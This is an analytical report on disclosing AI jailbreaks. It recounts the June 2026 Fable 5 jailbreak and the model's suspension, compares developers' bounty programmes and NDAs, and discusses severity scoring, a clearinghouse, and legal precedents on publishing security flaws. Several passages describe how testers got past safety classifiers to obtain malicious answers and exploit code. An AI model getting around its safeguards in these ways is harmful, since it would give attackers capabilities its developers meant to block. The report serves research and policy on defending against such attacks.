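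Users of repaired products have complained before. Several cyclists told BikePortland that Kryptonite's replacement locks were hard to open, and one had shaken his for so long outside a restaurant that he worried someone would take him for a thief. Fable 5's users fare somewhat better, because when the classifier stops a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

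A repair can be fast and work as intended without making anyone much safer, and this one may have done little to limit attackers. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 and several other models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found through the jailbreak, and could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The classifier restored a safety margin around Fable 5, which may matter for more serious attacks, but attackers could already get the capability it blocked from other models.

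### One technique at a time

Google doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because it thinks they take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

*Rapid Response* tested this claim by having a language model write many variations on each example of a jailbreak, then training a classifier on the results. With one example of each strategy, the best method cut the success rate of further attacks using those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks using altered versions by a factor of more than 15.

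These results partly support Barton-Cooper and Gleave. After a fifteenfold reduction, a technique that had always worked would still succeed about once in 15 attempts, which could be enough for a persistent attacker. Tests on known strategies also can't show how well a classifier will do against new ones, which could defeat it as Hobbs defeated Bramah's false notches.

Part of the disagreement is about what "fixing" means. If Google means removing the general weakness that makes jailbreaks possible, it is right that this will take years. But a finder reports a particular technique, and developers can often block it and many of its variations in days or weeks. Software makers accept reports of single flaws even though all programs contain flaws. If a jailbreak needs a long repair, a longer embargo is sensible, such as the 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown.

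Google could have made a better argument for its position. If each new classifier blocks a few more harmless requests, many small repairs could make a model tiresome to use, and a developer might do better to spend the effort on training the model to distinguish harmful requests more accurately. Nobody outside the companies can tell how close any model is to that point. Developers would also need to know which jailbreak techniques work to design the better training, so even this argument gives them a reason to collect reports.

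None of this shows that publishing a jailbreak gets it repaired sooner than reporting it privately would. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect some frustrated finders to publish in order to force a quick repair, which is how full disclosure worked in the 1990s. Publishing may well work, since a developer can hardly ignore a technique that thousands of people are trying. But the Fable 5 repair followed a government order, so it is poor evidence about the effect of publicity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each model's developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. Researchers could then use those records to repeat the comparison that Arora and colleagues made for software, this time for jailbreaks.

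### Why downloaded copies stay as they are

The developer of an open-weight model can also train and release a corrected version within weeks, which counts as a repair by the measure used in studies of patch speed. But copies already downloaded will not change, and someone who keeps one to misuse it has no reason to replace it or run an added classifier.

One exception is that many people pay a company to run open-weight models for them, and that company can install a corrected version or add a classifier for all its customers at once. A report to the larger hosting companies could protect against casual misusers, who may have neither the hardware nor the patience to run a large model themselves. It would not stop anyone who has both. The finder would also have to tell many companies instead of one, and any of them might leak the technique before the others had acted.

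## How jailbreaks are reported to developers

In June 2026 researchers at Amazon told Anthropic about a jailbreak in Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive also told the US Treasury Secretary, and by the next night Anthropic had withdrawn the model from every user. Most people who find jailbreaks have no such access to government and must choose among a handful of company programmes, some of which forbid them to discuss what they found even after the company has fixed it.

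### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic gave it classifiers to block dangerous requests about hacking. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had spent thousands of hours before the launch attacking these safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

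Davies, who leads the institute's attacks on safeguards, posted on launch day that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Within a few hours, the testers had got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was also testing Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that other companies' models were also a concern.

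On Friday at 1 p.m. the government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said the caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even its own employees in the United States. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

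The order also affected the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say which change had satisfied the government.

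### Where the accounts differ

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined the government's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. By his account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the government imposed the export controls "reluctantly". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a White House official who called them a last resort after hours of "begging". But a source close to Anthropic says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company never refused to fix anything and had no details of the problem when the government first called.

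Both accounts may be partly true. Anthropic kept the models running until the letter came, and it argued during Friday's calls that the technique was harmless. Officials who thought the jailbreak was dangerous could easily have interpreted that argument as a refusal.

Anthropic and the government also disagree about the launch. Anthropic claims the government explicitly approved it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), though another source close to the company said only that the government had not objected. An official complained that Anthropic released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible. That is true, but Anthropic had publicly disclosed the possibility at the launch, and no developer could release a model if it first had to rule out jailbreaks.

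The most important disagreement is about what the technique gave an attacker. According to Fox Business, which drew on administration officials, Amazon and five other companies unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's statement of 12 June described a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had left this out, although people familiar with Amazon's concerns said such code was the central issue, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

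The omission made the finding look milder than it was, but probably not by much, since even Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 could produce the same code. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's report and came to a similar view. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used ordinary defensive requests followed by several manual steps, on code whose flaws were already known or had been planted for the test. She thought nobody could block such requests without making the model worse at repairing software. The new classifier partly supports her view, since it blocks more harmless coding work than the old one. Anthropic chose her to read the report, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She believed no other outside expert had seen the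 report.

Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable 5, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was responding to an official's request rather than bypassing the developer on its own initiative.

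It is also uncertain whether Amazon's report was the main reason for the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Any evaluation of Amazon's finding must have been quick, because the letter went out about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. But officials had other worries about these models. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. The news site Semafor reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned the suspected access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

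Anthropic and the officials measured danger differently. Anthropic asked what Amazon's technique gave attackers that they could not get elsewhere. The officials considered how capable the model behind the safeguards was, and one told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. By that measure, any way around Fable 5's safeguards is alarming, whatever attackers first get from it. That would be a good argument if someone could have extended the technique to get around more of the safeguards. The UK institute's progress suggests that broader techniques were possible, but no public evidence shows that Amazon's led to one.

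The government's pressure got the jailbreak blocked without informing attackers. But if Anthropic and Moussouris are right about the flaw, the pressure was far out of proportion to it. Other developers noticed, and OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners after talking to officials. A company that has seen a rival's product taken off the market over a narrow jailbreak has one more reason to control whom people may tell about jailbreaks they find in its models.

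### The reporting routes, developer by developer

When Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the leading developers in August 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had programmes specifically for jailbreaks. The table gives the terms of the three main programmes as the companies and the survey described them in mid-2026.

| Programme | What it accepts | Who may report | Reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
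| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks that draw detailed answers about biological threats | Applicants it has accepted | Up to $35,000 | NDA; only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that unblock help with cyberattacks | Anyone | None | No NDA; allowed once the timing is agreed |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that pass a set biological test | Applicants it has accepted | $50,000 | NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |

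Anthropic's biology programme gives accepted testers a set of harmful questions and free access to a model with the company's current classifiers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* states that the company pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are, which it judges at its sole discretion. Testers may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but not the questions, the other testers' names, anything about the classifiers or any jailbreak.

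The hacking programme opened when the government lifted its controls on Fable 5. It lets finders report the same jailbreak to other developers.

**OpenAI.** The company began with a temporary programme for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. To win the $25,000 prize, a tester had to find one prompt that made the model answer all five of the programme's biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) also set out the terms of the non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that testers had to sign. In July the company made the programme permanent and doubled the reward, but OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) still requires applicants to sign an NDA. Since 28 July the programme has covered GPT-5.6 instead of GPT-5.5.

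Google's ordinary security programme excludes jailbreaks. Users can instead give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal in their country. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both. They received no acknowledgement of the thumbs-down, and the legal form carries a warning that Google may take no action. Neither option has a place to describe the jailbreak method, which Google's engineers would need to know to block it.

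**Meta and SpaceXAI** also exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's survey needs correcting on two points. The companies' own descriptions of the Anthropic and OpenAI bounties mention only biology, whereas the survey describes them as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A chemical-weapon jailbreak like Barton-Cooper's would therefore seem to fall outside both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that a finder who is turned down by a bounty, or won't sign an NDA, has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak of this kind. But in January 2026 Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a public form for universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats, though the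 form doesn't oblige the company to reply.

Personal contacts often matter more than any reporting form. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach people they knew inside the companies to get attention for a finding. Even then, developers disputed how serious it was, chose their own timetable for updating safeguards and did not promise to act. Researchers without such contacts can expect worse, since this was the experience of someone whose organisation tests models for many of these companies before release.

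The summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety, considered how they handle disclosure and bounties. It gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for assessing risk, while Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. OpenAI and Anthropic have jailbreak programmes and Google does not, so the grade is evidently too broad to show where a jailbreak report would be welcome.

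Oddly, Anthropic runs both the most open of these programmes and one of the most restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure, because after the suspension Anthropic badly needed to show that it handled hacking jailbreaks well. The timing supports them. But there would be good reason for tighter rules on biology even if the government had never intervened, because software owners can patch a flaw that a model has revealed, while nobody can take back instructions for a weapon.

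The open programme also has a weakness, because the finder has to agree the publication date with Anthropic. The company's policy on ordinary security flaws is similar. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to say nothing until it gives written permission. When Anthropic finds flaws in other makers' software, it sets the deadline itself.

### Why developers want silence, and what critics reply

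The strongest reason for an NDA is that a finder who publishes too early could give criminals a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. Anthropic's terms also protect material the company gives testers. If the harmful questions leaked, someone could prepare an attack that passed the test without being universal, and details of the classifiers would help people evade them.

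Neither reason explains why Anthropic forbids testers to discuss jailbreaks it has already resolved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that such terms mainly protect the companies' reputations. Developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside attack, and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Moussouris, whom they quote, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay.

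Developers have good grounds for keeping the methods behind biological weapons jailbreaks secret long after the first fix. A "resolved" jailbreak is often only partly resolved, because its method may work again in another form or still work on a competitor's model.

The danger of misuse does not justify keeping everything about a jailbreak secret. A tester might want to announce, for example, that a universal jailbreak had worked on a certain model in March and that the company had taken four months to block it. That information would be useful to customers and legislators but not to terrorists. The NDAs that testers sign cover it anyway. They allow disclosure with the company's permission, so a developer could be generous in practice, but testers have to sign before they know whether it will be.

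The restriction on telling other developers is even harder to defend. For ordinary flaws that affect several AI services, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to report separately to each company, and its hacking programme allows this too. A tester under the biology NDA needs permission to do so, and OpenAI's terms are at best unclear on whether testers may. Finders may therefore be least free to warn every affected company about the jailbreaks that could do the most damage, the universal ones that work on several companies' models. If Amazon's researchers had found a biological jailbreak as members of the biology programme, its terms would also have barred them from telling the government without Anthropic's consent.

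NDAs may put off skilled testers too. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 programme, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that the agreement would silence participants and leave them no recourse if the company rejected their work. One wrote that the subject interested them but that signing was "a lot to ask". These comments are thin evidence, because they don't show how many capable people stayed away. Some jailbreakers do publish on the social network X instead, where criminals can read the result before the developer has acted on it.

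Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but narrow them. Companies could still forbid testers to publish full prompts and harmful answers, but testers could publish a general account of their work once the weakness was fixed or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and any other developer whose model had the same weakness. This would keep secret nearly everything an attacker could use, and developers would seem to lose only some control over their publicity.

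### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Glasswing partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? The top score is for expert-level results that could do severe harm. If the model produces many false leads, the score falls, because the attacker needs expertise to sort them.
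- **Breadth.** How many kinds of target or task does the same technique work on? A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization.** Once attackers have the technique, how much work and skill with AI models do they need to turn it into an attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can attackers get hold of the technique?

The sum of the four scores places the jailbreak at one of five levels: 0 (none, or "informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if nobody can block the jailbreak soon, or if combining it with another jailbreak makes it more dangerous.

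If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a very common piece of logging software. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today scores zero, because attackers can now find it with any security scanner.

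By this rule, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5 being taken off the market would presumably have been rated level 0, since weaker models could do the same. The scale therefore settles the June dispute in Anthropic's favour, because it uses the company's measure of danger rather than the government's. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and Amazon is helping to develop it. But the rule lets each developer excuse a jailbreak of its own model by pointing to other companies' models. If three companies' models will all help with the same attack, a jailbreak of any one of them is rated level 0, although people would be safer if all three companies blocked it.

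The discoverability axis creates a different problem, because the finder's conduct can change the score. A technique gets the highest score if it is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating even when the technique and the model stay the same.

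This describes the risk correctly, since more people can use a published jailbreak. But using it to decide what to repair first rewards finders who publish over those who report privately. If two people find equally dangerous jailbreaks, and one posts hers online while the other reports his only to the developer, hers gets the higher score and may be repaired sooner. A finder whose private report has gone unanswered could even publish to raise the score. Scoring confidential techniques at zero also assumes that nobody else will find them, an assumption many open-source maintainers abandoned in 2026. It would be safer to base the score on how hard the technique was to find than on whether the finder keeps it secret.

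Anthropic promised to start work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, and to have a team watching its main reporting channels around the clock. It announced no repair times for less severe ones. The scale covers only hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on similar scales for other dangers, and mention BioTIER as an existing standard for biology. They also want each developer to publish its scoring rules in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and to let finders appeal to such an expert. The published statistics would show when company leaders overruled the expert.

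### An independent clearinghouse

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an organisation outside the companies to handle reports. This clearinghouse would check finders' identities and accept jailbreaks from them all year round. Its staff would grade each jailbreak on a common scale, and specialists would judge whether the model's answers were really dangerous. The clearinghouse would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund provided by the developers, and release statistics on how long each company took to make repairs.

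CERT/CC already does much of this for software. In July 2026 a group from six American universities, including Carnegie Mellon and MIT, released FLARE-AI as open-source software. It sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's existing process. People who find flaws therefore don't have to wait for a new institution. But the project is at an early stage, and developers can decline to respond.

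Parts of the clearinghouse exist elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about weaknesses in their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use this channel heavily and disclose how much they use it. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, to hand over new safeguards for testing, and to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that an executive order of 2 June created. Both arrangements depend on developers reporting weaknesses in their own products, and neither helps an outsider who finds one.

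Developers may have legal reasons not to join a clearinghouse. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company might avoid recording the risks of its models because the record could help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this explains some unanswered reports. They point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but it doesn't show that anyone ignored a report because of it. Still, a clearinghouse would create a dated, independent record of every warning a company received, so the company's lawyers might well advise against joining.

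After what happened to Fable 5, the plan to tell governments at once is likely to meet resistance too. An agreed severity score might have calmed that dispute, or at least given both sides the same facts to argue over. But a developer would still have to trust officials not to demand a model's withdrawal before the developer had finished checking the report. In July, Kessler reminded companies that the government has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose developers do not cooperate voluntarily.

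A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. If developers fund the bounties, they could threaten to stop when they dislike the grades.

The clearinghouse's hardest problem would be a developer that does nothing. CERT/CC can publish a software flaw if the maker fails to fix it, and makers know this. No responsible body could publish a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, so developers would not believe the same threat. The clearinghouse could, however, announce that a named company had failed to fix a critical weakness within 90 days of the report. That would embarrass the company and warn its customers, while telling attackers only that a weakness existed.

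## When courts, contracts and company rules stop publication

The NDAs in AI bug bounties bind only the testers who sign them. To stop anyone else from publishing, a company has to get a court order or deter them with a threatening letter. Companies have tried both, in disputes over music watermarks, car immobilisers and trailer locks. The outcome has depended more on which country's courts heard the case and what the company could claim to own than on how dangerous the information was.

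### A letter about music watermarks

In 2000 a music-industry group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), challenged the public to defeat technologies it might use to protect recordings. Four were watermarks, signals hidden in the music that a player can detect. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues defeated all four. According to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, they did not try to collect the cash prize, because winners had to sign an agreement not to discuss their research publicly. They wrote a paper instead, and an academic workshop accepted it.

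Matthew Oppenheim, a senior lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America and SDMI's secretary, then wrote the *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter* (2001). He argued that publishing the results would break the agreement every entrant had clicked to accept, which allowed attacks only on the sample files and only for the purposes of the challenge. He warned that it could also expose the team to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law against supplying the means to get round the protection on copyrighted works. He sent copies to Princeton's general counsel, Felten's head of department and the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the workshop's programme chair worked.

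On 26 April 2001, the day of the talk, Felten read a statement withdrawing the paper (Felten 2001). He explained that lawsuits are expensive and their outcomes uncertain, whatever the merits of the other side's case. The recording industry's lawyers then announced that they had never intended to sue.

Felten's team and USENIX, an association that runs a leading security conference, asked a federal court to declare that they had a right to publish. The industry promised not to sue over that conference, and the team presented the paper there in August. The judge dismissed the case in November, after the government stated that the DMCA did not apply to scientists studying such technologies. Felten said he would have preferred an enforceable ruling, according to *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) from EFF, the civil liberties group that supported him.

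The letter delayed the paper by only about four months, but the next researcher could rely only on other people's assurances. When the security firm IOActive later tried to report flaws in a digital lock, the lock's maker replied through lawyers who mentioned the DMCA, according to Dark Reading's *Vulnerability Disclosure Deja Vu*.

### Volkswagen and the missing sentence

In 2012 three researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege, found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, an immobiliser chip in the keys of many Volkswagen, Audi, Fiat, Honda and Volvo cars. Police had told them that thieves were taking cars in ways nobody could explain. Their 2015 paper, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, describes three attacks. The researchers used one of them, which took half an hour, to start several cars.

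The researchers told the chip's manufacturer, EM Microelectronic, in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present the paper. That was longer than the six months that is customary for hardware, according to Communications of the ACM. The French company Thales had designed the secret algorithm, EM put it on a chip, Delphi built the chip into an immobiliser, and Volkswagen bought the immobiliser. But Volkswagen did not learn of the paper until 23 May 2013. It then went to the High Court in London.

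Volkswagen sued for breach of confidence, which in English law can stop people from publishing a secret if they should have known it was one. The researchers had extracted the algorithm from Tango Programmer, a program they bought for €1,000 from a Bulgarian company. An earlier English judgment had allowed buyers to take a product apart to learn its secrets. According to Motor Law's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), Mr Justice Birss treated this case differently because the program's origins were "murky" and the researchers had made little effort to find out whether its makers had obtained the algorithm lawfully.

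An order made before trial restricts speech that may turn out to be lawful, so the judge first had to decide whether the claimants would probably win. He concluded that they probably would. He then weighed academic freedom against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars" and, on 25 June, forbade the researchers to publish the key sections.

Under Birss's order, the researchers could still warn that they had worked out the algorithm and that an attack existed, and the makers now knew enough to do something about it. A reader quotes these passages of the judgment in a comment on CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013), a post in which Felten compared the case with his own. Birss also wrote that he would have refused an order meant only to spare Volkswagen embarrassment. He called the researchers' appeals to responsible disclosure "self-justification" because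 they had refused to cut even one definition when EM and Delphi asked.

The judgment was more careful than its critics allowed. Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson, of Royal Holloway, University of London, objected that it showed a poor understanding of cryptography. Cryptographers expect a good system to stay secure even when attackers know how it works, so a system that depends on a secret algorithm is already weak. That principle is right for designing an immobiliser, but it doesn't help someone who already owns a badly designed one.

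Ross Anderson of Cambridge complained that thieves would carry on as before while honest people would not know what was wrong. Motor Law replied that Volkswagen and Thales knew, and they were the ones who could fix it. But the paper explains that owners could also protect their cars against the half-hour attack by changing a few settings in the key's chip with a suitable reader. Few drivers have such a reader, but a garage might. The injunction covered only part of the paper, but ITPro's *VW gets High Court to ban scientists* reported that the University of Birmingham, where Garcia by then worked, had put off publishing it "in any form" while it took advice. That delay also kept the remedy from owners.

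Verdult's talk at the 2013 conference left out the technical core. The researchers also posted a digital fingerprint of the withheld paper so that they could later prove what they had written. According to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015), two years passed before they and Volkswagen agreed that the paper could appear without one sentence describing a component of the chip's calculations. It is hard to see why they could not have agreed to something similar in June 2013.

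It is less clear whether the delay protected anyone. The researchers understood that the industry had since taken measures against two of the three attacks. The other exploited a weakness in the algorithm's design, which nobody could fix without replacing the algorithm. According to the security company Bitdefender, the program containing the algorithm had been on the internet since 2009, so a capable criminal could have extracted it too. But the criminal would also have had to find the weaknesses, which the paper would have revealed.

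A different court might well have refused the injunction. In 2008 the chip-maker NXP asked a Dutch judge to stop another Radboud paper, on flaws in the Mifare Classic chip used in Dutch and London transport cards. The judge refused, reasoning that a democratic society needs scientists to be able to publish and that the researchers had disclosed the flaws carefully. Volkswagen could sue in England only because Garcia had changed jobs in February 2013.

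### The trailer lock and the drinks can

Proven Industries, a Florida company, sells a $130 trailer lock and posted a video boasting about how much the lock could withstand. Someone suggested that Trevor McNally, a former marine who opens locks on YouTube, should try to open it. According to The Locksmith Journal's *McNally vs Proven Industries Court Drama Gets Crazier*, the company replied that he only went after easy locks. He then opened it with a strip of metal cut from a drinks can.

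Proven sued McNally on 1 May 2025 for defamation and for infringing its copyright by using part of its promotional video. It asked for an emergency order that would make him take down his videos about its locks and post no more. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused on 25 June in *Proven Industries, Inc. v. McNally* (2025). The written order does not repeat the reasons the judge gave at a hearing, but Vice's *This Lock Company Tried Suing a Guy for Picking Its Lock* reports that she considered the video accurate and McNally's use of the company's footage fair. Proven's lawyer had admitted that an employee successfully repeated the trick. The defence asked whether the company had considered fixing the lock instead of suing, and the case ended soon afterwards.

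Proven also tried to have the court seal the record, including the court's order against it. It alleged that McNally's followers had published private details about its staff and sent death threats and racial abuse. Chris Dangerfield, The Locksmith Journal's columnist, condemned any harassment but pointed out that Proven had named these people in its own filings, which were already online.

Those filings are unusually informative about customers. Proven complained that after the videos more people returned its locks, left bad reviews and stopped clicking on its advertisements, and it presented this as damage. But these are also the people Hobbs and Dodd wanted to inform, and some of them got their money back. However, the company had a commercial reason to make the losses look large, and a returned lock does not show that its owner bought a better one.

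Volkswagen could base its complaint on a secret algorithm that belonged to somebody. Any buyer could find the fault in Proven's lock, so the company had to argue about film clips and its reputation. The locksmiths angry with Blaze had no legal claim, and wrote to his university. Of the three complaints, only Volkswagen's led a judge to weigh the risk of theft against the value of publication, and it got that far because of doubts about where a piece of software had come from.

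### True information that helps criminals

A state could instead ban information because it is dangerous, whoever owns it. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, was finishing an article on this subject when he came across Blaze's master-key paper. In *Master Keys Vulnerable*, a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that he found the claim persuasive and advised anyone responsible for a building with master keys to keep it in mind.

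The article, *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), asks when the US Constitution should let the government punish people for information that helps criminals but also has lawful uses. Volokh's answer is that it should usually protect them. A chemistry textbook helps poisoners, and a newspaper report on a burglary may teach burglars, but a rule against everything a criminal might use would take a great deal away from everyone else. He makes three exceptions:

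- The speaker tells a few particular people, knowing that they will probably use the information for a crime.
- The information has almost no lawful use, as with somebody else's password.
- It could cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even though it is also valuable.

Under these rules a state could not have punished Blaze or McNally, who addressed the public about products people owned. It could punish someone who taught a jailbreak to a terrorist cell. Posting a jailbreak online that gets a model to help with ordinary hacking would probably be protected, since developers and researchers can use it to test models and the third exception is for much worse harms.

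A universal jailbreak for biological weapons is the difficult case. The prompt contains no instructions for making a weapon, so its reader still has to get accurate ones from the model and then carry them out. The third exception would seem to apply if the model could supply what a competent but untrained person lacked, but a ban would be hard to justify if its answers added little to a textbook. A court would therefore have to judge how dangerous the model was, which Anthropic and US officials could not agree on in the case of Fable 5. The government restricted that model, which avoided the question of what the finders were allowed to say.

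Volokh's exceptions also don't account for timing. A jailbreak that would be dangerous to publish on Monday may be harmless by Friday if the developer has blocked it. A court would struggle to keep up with changes this fast, given that the Volkswagen injunction lasted two years.

### Accounts, contracts and anti-hacking laws

Constitutional protection for speech restrains governments but does not stop a company from closing an account. McNally could buy a lock and do as he liked with it at home, but someone who tests a hosted model uses the developer's computers on the developer's terms, which usually forbid attempts to get harmful answers. SDMI's agreement similarly gave permission only for the purposes the organiser had chosen. An AI company can also end the research immediately, without a lawyer or a judge. It can't do this to someone running an open-weight model at home, although a licence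 may still contain restrictions.

Contracts seem to worry researchers more than anti-hacking laws do. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes a study in which researchers in the United States and Britain most often named breach of a system's terms of service as a legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act came next, followed by the DMCA, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud.

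*Above the Parapets* (2026), an advocacy group's summary, reports that Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas interviewed 36 researchers about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who help people in legal trouble. They chose researchers who had already run into legal risk, so the study does not show how common such trouble is, and it covers computer research in general, not only AI. Out of fear, some researchers abandoned projects or withdrew talks. Others told nobody about flaws they had found, and three of these received offers of "life-changing money" for the flaws and their silence. One researcher who received such an offer considered it but reported not selling. When a legal threat keeps a researcher silent, the maker cannot repair the flaw, and a criminal may be able to buy it.

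A legal threat can work even if it is legally weak. Researchers told Pisaniello and colleagues that even doubtful threats that were never followed up were expensive and disruptive. One lawyer, however, had found that companies often gave up as soon as a lawyer replied. Researchers had worse experiences with their own universities' lawyers, whose job is to protect the university. This helps explain why Oppenheim sent Princeton copies of his letter.

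The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids using a computer without permission or beyond the permission given. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, and since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. Someone who jailbreaks a model by typing prompts into their own account therefore seems unlikely to be prosecuted. The risk rises if the developer bans them and they return under a false name, because researchers who hid their identity have been accused of fraud. Like the assurances Felten received, the policy is not law, so a later administration can drop it, and it does not stop companies from suing. Britain's government promised in late 2025 to revise the Computer Misuse Act.

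Copyright law can cause trouble for someone who asks a chatbot forbidden questions. The DMCA forbids bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the US Copyright Office, can grant exemptions, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another that would let them test AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour.

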